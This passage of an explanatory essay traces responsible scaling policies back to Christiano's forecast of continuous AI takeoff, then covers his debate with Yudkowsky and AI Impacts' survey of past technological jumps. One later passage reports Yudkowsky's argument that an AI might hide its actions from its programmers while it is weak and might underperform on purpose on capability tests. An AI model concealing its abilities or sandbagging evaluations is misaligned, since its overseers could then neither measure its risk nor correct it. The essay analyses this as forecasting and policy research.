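# Forecasts of Gradual AI Progress and the Origins of Responsible Scaling Policies

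## What responsible scaling policies are, and the claim about their origin

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI developer's public statement of which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop building or releasing more capable systems until those protections improve. The AI company Anthropic published the first RSP on September 19, 2023. A week later ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a general description of RSPs and what a good one should contain. ARC Evals began inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and later became independent and changed its name to METR. Several other companies have since written similar documents under other names.

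Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that AI would probably transform the world through gradual improvement. Before anyone built an extremely capable system, someone would build a slightly worse one that would already change a great deal. RSPs may be an application of this forecast. If abilities rise gradually, a weak and mostly harmless version of a dangerous ability appears first, so a developer can test for it and wait for the result before adding costly protections. This account of the policies' origin is plausible and partly documented. But the shared authors and similar reasoning could exist even if the policies did not come from the forecast, and ARC Evals did not mention takeoff forecasts in its 2023 description of RSPs.

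### How such a policy works

METR's September 2023 description, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, illustrated the idea with a language model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A person with enough expertise in biology could probably build one already. METR worried that a future model would supply that expertise to people who lack it, for example by walking them through laboratory protocols.

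A developer of such a model would need strong protection against theft before it was safe to build the model. A thief would want the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Before letting anyone use the model, the developer would also need monitoring, usage limits and refusal training reliable enough to prevent any user from getting help with a weapon. Without these restrictions, it would have to keep everyone, including its own staff, from using the model. If its security were too weak, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and develop no more models with such abilities until the security was strong enough. A developer with both the restrictions and the security could keep offering the model, which would probably also be valuable for medical research.

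An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place", and a capability threshold is the level of ability at which the stricter protections become necessary. An RSP lets AI development continue until a test finds the danger, whereas a moratorium stops it before anyone has observed the danger. ARC Evals hoped that this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. The group named five components of a good policy (limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability). Anthropic sorted its own protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

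"Scaling" ordinarily means using more training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model. Developers have generally obtained more capable models this way. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) used the word for any broad increase in the capabilities of AI systems, whether it came from more compute or from better algorithms. ARC Evals also included better tools, better prompting and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

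*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Researchers therefore often speak of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling the efficiency counts as doubling the compute. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer uses three times as much compute as before with algorithms three times as efficient, which increases effective compute ninefold.

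An RSP depends on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could contribute to a catastrophe. ARC Evals specialized in testing for autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. For other risks, Anthropic described testing in stages, perhaps starting with a simple multiple-choice exam and moving to a more thorough test only if the model did well. A model that refuses a task is not counted as unable to do it. Anthropic's reason was that someone with the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than one percent of the original training cost.

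Anthropic acknowledged that no evaluation can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, so it meant its tests to trigger somewhat below the level it considered dangerous. The distance between these two levels is the safety buffer. It offers no protection if a model's abilities can rise from below the first level to above the second between one test and the next.

### Speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to transforming it. Debates about takeoff conflate how fast capabilities rise with whether they rise without jumps. People have added to the confusion by using "slow takeoff" for answers to both questions.

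Christiano's own definition of slow takeoff concerns speed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Continuous takeoff, or gradualism, is the view that AI reaches each level of capability after passing through slightly weaker ones, with no large jump. Its opposite is a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that even a very abrupt takeoff can be drawn as a steep continuous curve, so "continuous" does not have its mathematical sense here.

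*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives an example of progress that was continuous and quick. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, a type of image-making AI, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper in between made minor improvements on the last and used more compute, and no single project made a large advance over the others.

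The same can happen to a whole economy. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can substitute for human workers, so total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose AI output triples every year, human output grows by two percent a year, and both equal 100 in the fourth year.

| Year | AI output | Human output | Total | Growth of total over the year |
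|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.2 | 92.4 | 93.6 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 94.2 | 97.9 | 5% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 96.1 | 107.2 | 9% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 98.0 | 131.4 | 23% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 52% |
| 5 | 300 | 102 | 402 | 101% |

AI output in the table grows by the same factor each year, with no jump, so anyone who had measured it from the start could have predicted the last row. Yet the economy grows by five percent in the first year and doubles in the fifth. This narrowly qualifies as a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, because total output more than doubles over the first four years before it doubles in a single year.

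AI progress could also jump once and then be slow. If one invention raised AI output from 1 to 30 in a month, and output then grew by two percent a year, the advance would be discontinuous, but the economy would still look familiar a decade later.

When a policy relies on tests, the continuity of progress affects whether there is a warning, and the speed of progress affects how much time the warning leaves. *takes on takeoff* lists reasons to fear jumps: there may be little or no time between a warning and a catastrophe, safety methods that worked before the jump may fail after it, and the calm beforehand may create false security. Smooth progress removes much of that problem, but the time to respond may still be short. In 2023, Anthropic chose to aim for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer crosses that buffer in about ten months.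 If the rate of progress doubles, so that effective compute grows 81-fold a year, the developer crosses it in about five months, which may be less time than it takes to build security against a well-resourced thief.

### The main dates

- **2015:** The research group AI Impacts begins to collect cases of sudden jumps in past technologies.
- **February 2018:** Christiano publishes *Takeoff speeds*.
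- **May 2020:** Hernandez and Brown publish their measurements of algorithmic efficiency.
- **January 2023:** Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, releases a model of takeoff that uses effective compute.
- **September 19, 2023:** Anthropic's first RSP takes effect.
- **September 26, 2023:** ARC Evals publishes its description of RSPs.
- **December 4, 2023:** ARC Evals becomes METR.
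- **October 15, 2024:** Anthropic's second version takes effect.
- **February 24, 2026:** Anthropic (2026) releases a third version, a complete rewrite.
- **November 5, 2026:** METR releases an assessment of how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. AP (2026) reports that the company is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.
- **November 10, 2026:** Anthropic states in a securities filing, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes, that it has met its policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress.
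- **November 30, 2026:** Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports.

### The claim and what would test it

The claim is that RSPs grew out of the forecast of continuous takeoff. It has three parts: the same people made the forecasts and designed the policies, the forecast is a necessary premise of the policies, and the policies' unit of measurement comes from the forecast. Each part could be true even if the others were false.

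The best-documented part of the claim is who was involved. METR, then called ARC Evals, credited Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" of RSPs, and thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Painter recalled in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), that METR had formulated the idea in early 2023 with input from Christiano and other advisers.

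These acknowledgments show who did the work, but not that a view about takeoff led anyone to it. A memo, post or interview from before September 2023 in which a designer gave gradual progress as a reason for conditional limits would be much stronger evidence. Earlier proposals of the same kind by people outside the takeoff debate would count against the claim, and Anthropic did name emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US alongside ARC Evals' framework. Christiano himself still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so he had reason to want a policy that did not depend entirely on his being right.

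Forecasters have remained interested in the policies. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) proposed a threshold and warning signs for RSPs to include. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, now works at METR. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she judged that Anthropic had apparently crossed its acceleration threshold (Cotra, 2026). Both pieces are too recent to be evidence about how the policies began.

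Whether the policies need to assume continuity is partly a question of logic. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* makes the general point that dealing with problems as they come up is much more workable if each system is only slightly better than its predecessors. *Responsible scaling policy TLDR*, a short summary by someone who did not speak for ARC Evals, lists as an assumption of RSPs that one can define tasks which are "(very) leading indicators" of each risk. If a dangerous ability can arrive without earlier signs, no such tasks exist.

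However, this premise is narrower than Christiano's forecast. A developer that relies on tests only has to believe that dangerous abilities will not cross the buffer between one test and the next. It doesn't need a view about world output, and it could form this belief from experience with language models, without having read anything about takeoff.

Statements in which the designers spell out the assumption would support this part of the claim. Anthropic made one in October 2024, when it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and judged the risk minimal for the present because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That is good evidence that the company relied on continuity a year into the policy, but weaker evidence about why it adopted the policy. Justifications that don't rely on the premise count against the claim.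 ARC Evals gave three main reasons for RSPs in 2023: they appeal to people with very different estimates of the risk, they help in deciding which protections to build first, and they would provide practice for later regulation. None of these was a forecast of gradual progress. Anthropic has also kept its policy while allowing that the premise may fail. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

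Davidson's report and Anthropic's policy both use effective compute as a unit. Davidson used it to estimate how far AI had to go between automating a fifth of cognitive tasks and automating all of them. Eight months later, Anthropic used it to decide when to test its models. If the policy cited Davidson's report or defined the unit with the same choices he made, that would be evidence of borrowing. An older common source would weaken the case, and earlier research on algorithmic progress is a possible one. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, were measuring algorithmic progress as compute saved. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which also appeared before Davidson's report, explains the doubling of effective compute by reference to their work. Anthropic could have taken the unit directly from that research, in which case the shared unit would show only that Davidson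 and Anthropic drew on the same literature.

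## Christiano's 2018 argument that AI progress will be continuous

In 2018 Christiano joined a dispute that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued on a blog in 2008, about how suddenly AI would change the world. Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution, spread over decades, with each invention making the next one easier. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in between a few hours and a few years, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson also thought the first such AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers, an idea that came to seem less likely as machine learning advanced.

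Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on his blog, *The Sideways View*, on February 24, 2018. He agreed with Hanson that change would be gradual, but wrote in comments on the essay that he disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims and thought they distracted from the best part of the argument. In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in writing, then debated it with Christiano in a live chat. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), quotes much of the essay alongside Yudkowsky's objections.

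### The doubling test

Christiano wanted a prediction on which the two camps would differ, hence his four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. If output doubles in *n* years at a steady rate, it grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 each year:

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---:|
| 25 years (roughly the present rate) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
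| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano therefore expected the world economy to grow by an average of about 19 percent a year for some years before it grew by 100 percent in any single year. He expected the same pattern at slower growth rates, with the economy doubling over eight years before it first doubled in two.

Growth doesn't have to hold steady at 19 percent. Growth of 10, 15, 20 and 32 percent in four successive years also doubles the economy, and the takeoff would still count as "slow", a relative term here, if the economy doubled again in the fifth year. Christiano thought that AI powerful enough for growth of perhaps 50 percent a year would precede AI powerful enough for 100 percent, probably by years rather than months or decades.

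Christiano described the opposing view as one in which annual growth jumps from 3 percent to 3,000 percent without passing through 30 percent. Yudkowsky rejected this as a description of his view. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent until an AI killed everyone, so nobody would ever record a year of 3,000 percent growth. But he accepted that the test distinguished their views. If an AI's consumption of the solar system counted as the first one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

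Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for past episodes in which growth sped up this abruptly, using the same four-to-one ratio over longer periods. One near miss came after 1300, when world output doubled within 300 years although it had not doubled in the previous 1,200. The episode does not strictly qualify because output had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth may have been recovery.

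### Why a weaker system should come first

The first of the argument's two premises is that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one, because a worse version of a technology is easier to make. Christiano also gave a financial reason. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much and trained an AI that would only transform it. Six months of enormous profits would almost certainly have justified the cost.

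The other premise is that an AI slightly worse than the incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both premises hold, the transformation starts before the most capable system exists, and the builders of that system do not suddenly overtake everyone else.

Yudkowsky accepted that the first premise is usually true in some sense but called the second "a massively invalid reasoning step". He argued that a predecessor can share 95 percent of a system's technology and have much less than 10 percent of its effect. He wrote that nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength.

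Christiano answered in the chat that he cared about what an earlier system could do, and had no strong view about how much technology it would share with a later one. If one AI can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he argued, then years earlier there was a system that could have done so in a month, and that system would have got there first. This version of the argument is better because it can no longer be refuted by counting the ideas that the two systems share. It also needs more evidence, since it depends on how often inventions have had predecessors that did nearly the same job. AI Impacts' survey of past technologies bears on that question.

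Near the start of his essay, Christiano says both camps agree that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would change the world very fast. They disagree about the period just before it. If weaker systems are already transforming the economy by then, AI "has a larger impact on the world, sooner", which the label "slow takeoff" obscures. If two people both expect superintelligence in 2040, the one who believes in slow takeoff should expect upheaval during the 2030s, while the other can expect 2039 to look fairly ordinary. The label has continued to draw criticism. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* page lists a September 2024 post titled "'Slow' takeoff is a terrible term for 'maybe even faster takeoff, actually'".

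Yudkowsky thought this way of putting it was disingenuous, because it treats the date of superintelligence as fixed. People who expect gradual progress usually expect large effects to come later than people who expect a jump do. He was right about that, and Christiano's point is best read as the claim that, for any given date of superintelligence, disruption comes earlier if progress is gradual.

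### Reasons to expect a jump

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. According to Alexander, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. The step from chimpanzees to humans took about seven million years, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. That would be equivalent to about one year in the history of AI, though Alexander called this comparison very forced.

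Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science. Selection steadily improves the traits it selects for, but other traits can change abruptly. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so if a simple change would make their systems far more useful, they will make it early, when the systems are still weak. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because management had neglected an obvious step.

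Yudkowsky thought this explained why the step came late in evolution but not why it was so large. Natural selection adds few genes at a time. Our ancestors' brains evolved for chipping flint and outwitting one another, and turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. He concluded that some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up many abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar one. Christiano's reply weakens the analogy as a forecast, because developers and evolution select for different things, but it doesn't show that no such change exists.

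A reader of the essay raised a stronger version of the objection, pointing out that the mathematician John von Neumann was vastly better at technical work than other people, though his brain was about the same size. Christiano said his reply still applied, but less strongly, because evolution had come closer to selecting humans for technical ability.

AI progress could also jump if AI stayed limited until somebody discovered the one key insight that makes general intelligence work, which Christiano called the "secret sauce". He answered that technologies have seldom developed this way and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked his opponents for their best historical examples. Yudkowsky offered fission weapons, the Wright brothers' airplane, AlphaGo, the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for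 predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano had himself named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the usual pattern.

Christiano said that Go AI progressed quickly with AlphaGo because the field moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even then the jump was worth only a few years of earlier progress. In a crowded field, competitors have already made the easy improvements. He estimated in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected the figure to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

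Yudkowsky doubted that money would be spread so evenly. In a follow-up the next day, he wrote that "Takeoff speeds" assumes a world without secrets, in which nobody can spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before someone else has spent $100 million on it. The first airplane cost little compared with what the world was spending on transport. Similarly, a trillion dollars could go into AI research while a small side project produced the decisive prototype. This is a weakness in the argument from competition, which works only if investors can tell which approaches matter.

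A threshold of generality could also produce a jump. An AI above the threshold could keep learning by itself and reach any level of ability given enough time, while an AI below it could learn only certain things. Christiano accepted that such a threshold might exist but thought AI would cross it while still weak. If generality is so valuable, he argued, designers will give up speed or low cost to get it as early as possible. He suspected that people could already have built such systems in 2018 but hadn't because the systems would have been extremely slow.

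Yudkowsky conceded it was "very plausibly true" that the first general systems would be weaker than humans, but he objected to what Christiano concluded from this. He argued that once a laboratory had an exciting but weak general system, it could put a hundred times more computing power into it, and that Christiano's argument gave no reason to think the next stage would take years. He added that an early general AI might have skills that no early human had, such as writing code or mastering Go after a day of practice.

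Recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that designs better AI still, was central to the 2008 debate. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops do not behave so smoothly, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each neutron produces on average *k* neutrons in the next generation. If *k* is 0.999, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), or 1,000 neutrons, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 0.2 percent higher, at 1.001, the number of neutrons keeps growing, and the 10,000th generation alone contains about 22,000.

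Alexander was not convinced that AI has a similar tipping point. Neutrons get lost, but an AI can keep any improvement it finds, so any system that reliably improves itself is already above the threshold. The speed of progress then depends on how long each improvement takes. Christiano expected people and AI to share the work for some time. At some point, AI would double the speed of the whole field of AI research. It would double it again after perhaps another six months, then again after three months, and so on. Taken literally, these shrinking intervals add up to twelve months. Progress would be continuous in Christiano's sense because it would pass through every intermediate speed, but only about a year would separate the first doubling from an explosion.

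Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research and later began doing so, because the AI's abilities would have built up unused. His forecast of gradual change therefore depends partly on what developers choose to do.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research. In 2021 Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires as techniques improve. This is the algorithmic part of effective compute, which Hernandez and Brown had measured a year earlier.

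Near the end of the essay, Christiano asked whether many weak arguments for a jump might add up to a strong one. He thought not, because each was compatible with continuous change. Yudkowsky replied that someone could write the opposite essay, taking fast takeoff as the default and finding each argument for smooth progress inconclusive. Much of the disagreement is about which side has the burden of proof. Alexander thought Yudkowsky had it. He wrote that a traveler who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau and met three cliffs would still need positive evidence to believe that the biggest cliff of all lies just out of sight.

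### The search for a bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming vindication from events he had not predicted, and offered to bet with him on almost anything. For much of the chat, the two could not find a question they disagreed on that would be settled while both were alive.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding assistant. Christiano expected its value to start at less than $10 million a year and then double every year or so. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. He might have bet on "literally anything else" happening, but they could not agree on a measure, because programmers might adopt the tool slowly even if its abilities jumped, and competition might keep its revenue far below its value to users.

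Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to a bet on world economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if clearly caused by AI, would sound much more like Christiano's picture than his own. But Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when the world ended. Christiano later drafted terms in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, where he put a 25 percent chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045. He admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before that date unless the world ended.

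The one bet they settled on was whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by 2025. Christiano recorded it in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano calculated that a gold-level performance would be one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability. If no AI managed it, that would be about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favor, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky 84.

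In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model was a general-purpose system that worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access. A commenter under Christiano's post later noted that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed this.

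Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result bears only loosely on continuity. Christiano had written beforehand that an AI gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to 50. He had also warned that the bet tested little about crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) also points out that, two months before the medal, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad. The medal came sooner than a forecaster in 2022 would have expected, but it would have been much less surprising to one following the field in June 2025.

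Readers of the original debate shifted somewhat toward Yudkowsky's view. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first fell by about four points, to 69 percent. In an informal survey that ran from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7. No new evidence about AI had appeared in the meantime, so these changes reflect how persuasive the two men were.

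### Output as a measure of AI progress

Yudkowsky found it odd to discuss the arrival of superintelligence in terms of GDP, because output depends on what people are allowed to do as well as on what is technically possible. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time was spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add little to output. An AI that could build houses would run into the laws that stop people from building them. He expected output to stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around such barriers, and by then a change in GDP would come too late to serve as a warning.

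Christiano thought this might hold in some countries but was unlikely to hold worldwide, because AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and some government would allow it. He also expected adoption delays to shrink gradually, with moderately powerful AI taking a moderate amount of time to spread.

A simpler difficulty arises even if nobody obstructs anything. In the earlier example, AI output triples every year and adds to human output that grows by 2 percent. The total then grows by 2 percent plus 198 percent multiplied by AI's share of it. While AI makes up 1 percent of output, the economy grows by about 4 percent, which is close to a good ordinary year. At a share of 10 percent it grows by 22 percent, and at one half by 101 percent, although AI output has tripled every year throughout. Christiano made the same point in the chat, saying that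 when a fast-growing quantity overtakes a slow one, their sum bends rather sharply even though neither has jumped.

If AI output in the same economy quadruples every year instead of tripling, the economy fails his test. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output is about half of human output, and total output has risen by only about 61 percent over the previous four years. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI output grows as smoothly as before.

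Price indexes further distort measurements of AI's economic impact. Statisticians measure real output against the price of a basket of goods. If AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper and the price of the other half doesn't change, the basket costs 55 percent of what it did. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over 50 percent. Output figures would be nearly the same in both cases, even though the two worlds would be very different.

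Replacing GDP with a technical measure brings another problem. Alexander relates that after the debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from the perplexity figures which abilities would appear at which point, since a model might be useless at one score and useful at a slightly better one. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that people can always find a smooth line afterwards, but can't use it to tell in advance where the important abilities lie. Christiano called the objection "totally bogus" and offered gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark people were then measuring. He said that if his critics cared about something else, they should propose a measure of it.

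Of these objections, Gwern's matters most for responsible scaling policies, because particular dangerous abilities may not improve in small steps even if compute or perplexity follows a smooth trend.

### A world already changed by weaker AI

Christiano concluded that the most powerful AI would "emerge in a world where crazy stuff is already happening", and probably one in which everyone was already alarmed. People would see that AI was going to transform the world well before it could kill them. Researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand and respond. But he warned that all this would take only a few years and that people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance.

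In the essay, Christiano forecast how much warning people would get. He did not propose that developers test for dangerous abilities, set thresholds or promise to pause. A reader could accept the whole forecast and still prefer an immediate moratorium, government licensing or more research.

Yudkowsky doubted that people would use the warning well. In 2021 he wrote that the world had been alarmed by Covid but still had not scrambled to build more vaccine factories. He also argued that the warning might never be visible. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its actions from its programmers will come before one that can hide all of them. The earlier AI has good reason to behave well, since it would get caught if it didn't, and its operators are pleased to see a cooperative system. So an ability can grow smoothly while the behavior that would reveal it appears suddenly. This is a reason to test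 what models can do instead of waiting for incidents, but it also casts doubt on the tests, because a model that expects people to restrict it may have reason to do badly on them.

Yudkowsky did not think his wider case depended on any of this. He and Nate Soares write in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that takeoff speed does not affect the outcome, which only requires AI to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world. They consider a fast takeoff fairly likely and treat the possibility as a reason to act soon.

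Alexander's 2022 account of the debate came closer to the later policies. He wrote that a slow takeoff would leave time to test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond, and bring governments on board, whereas a fast takeoff would require people to prepare all the necessary theory without any trial and error. He published this link between gradual progress and testing more than a year before the first RSP, but he was a commentator on the debate, and the designers of the policies may have reached the same idea without him.

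## The AI Impacts survey of sudden jumps in past technologies

Christiano's argument depends on the general claim that someone usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds a very powerful one. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts began checking such claims three years before his essay.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains why the group surveyed past technologies. People who studied AI disagreed about whether it would advance in a jump, and the answer affected which research was worth doing. If a jump was coming, AI was more likely to arrive early, shift power abruptly and be dangerous. It would also be less useful to work out when current trends would reach human level, and more useful to study how to prepare or get a warning. The group planned to find out how often other technologies had jumped, use that as a starting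 estimate for AI, and then adjust it for whatever is special about AI. The project also appears in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program*, which funded research on AI risk.

In 2015, AI Impacts knew of only two good examples of abrupt progress. Grace (2015), in *Introducing research bounties*, offered rewards of up to $500 to anyone who sent in an example. AI Impacts eventually collected about ninety suggestions, some of them by searching for images of abrupt graphs.

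### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the measurement with an invented example. A technology that had been improving by two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the machine came 95 years early. If the earlier trend was exponential, the same calculation uses doublings instead of units.

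The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. They called a jump robust if the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. Even a very large jump might not count as robust if the earlier data were sparse or noisy.

The survey relied heavily on judgment, since the researchers had to decide where each trend began and whether it was linear or exponential. In doubtful cases they leaned toward exponential. If a technology stalled for a century and then made up all the lost progress at once, they recorded no jump. This rule excludes cases similar to the one in which Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely, where AI's abilities build up unused and people then begin to use them.

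### Nuclear weapons

The largest familiar jump is the atomic bomb. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945.

On a linear trend, explosives gained 1.5 units per thousand years, so the bomb's gain of 4,498 units would have taken about three million years. On an exponential trend, the rise from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 would take about 11.1 doublings, or roughly 5,600 years.

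AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses an exponential trend to get about 7,000 years. The group's data run from the year 800 to 1942 and end at 1.85, so one doubling took about 605 years. The bomb was worth 11.2 doublings, or about 6,800 years, and the difference comes from rounding. The group says other ways of drawing the trend still give more than three thousand years, though a straight line gives far more than that. The bomb was far off the trend whichever curve is used, but the number of years depends almost entirely on the curve.

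The result also depends on what is measured. TNT cost about $10,400 per ton in 2014 dollars. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of equivalent explosive power to manufacture, or $111,000 including a share of the Manhattan Project's costs. AI Impacts had too little price data to measure a trend, but it found no clear sign that the bomb was more cost-effective than TNT. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* reaches a similar conclusion about the wartime bombs, and estimates that nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950. The cost of destruction may therefore have fallen over several years, even though the power of a single bomb jumped suddenly.

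*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) attributes the jump to physics. Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. Grace also argued that nobody could have built a weak nuclear weapon first, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. A commenter disagreed, noting that a bomb made of poor plutonium fizzles with a fraction of the usual power, and that the United States later built a nuclear weapon equivalent to only ten tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the relevant question was whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to make in the 1940s, which nobody in the exchange could answer.

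People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are often thinking of a chain reaction, as in Yudkowsky's example of a reactor, where the reaction takes place within a single pile of uranium. Grace (2015) pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this has little to do with the jump in weapons technology. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and even if bombs had grown steadily stronger from then until 1945, explosives would have advanced each year by about a thousand years' worth of earlier progress. Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The history of the bomb is therefore weak evidence for a jump in AI, though this doesn't settle whether self-improving AI would behave like a reactor.

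### The results of April 2020

By April 2020 the group had examined 37 trends, or 38 by the count on the project's main page. Grace reported ten events that caused large robust jumps and five that caused moderate robust ones. Another 48 events departed from the group's best guess by at least ten years, but the trends were so unclear that these departures were not very surprising.

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), which the group later updated, lists the ten large events. The sizes below come from the project's main page.

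| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
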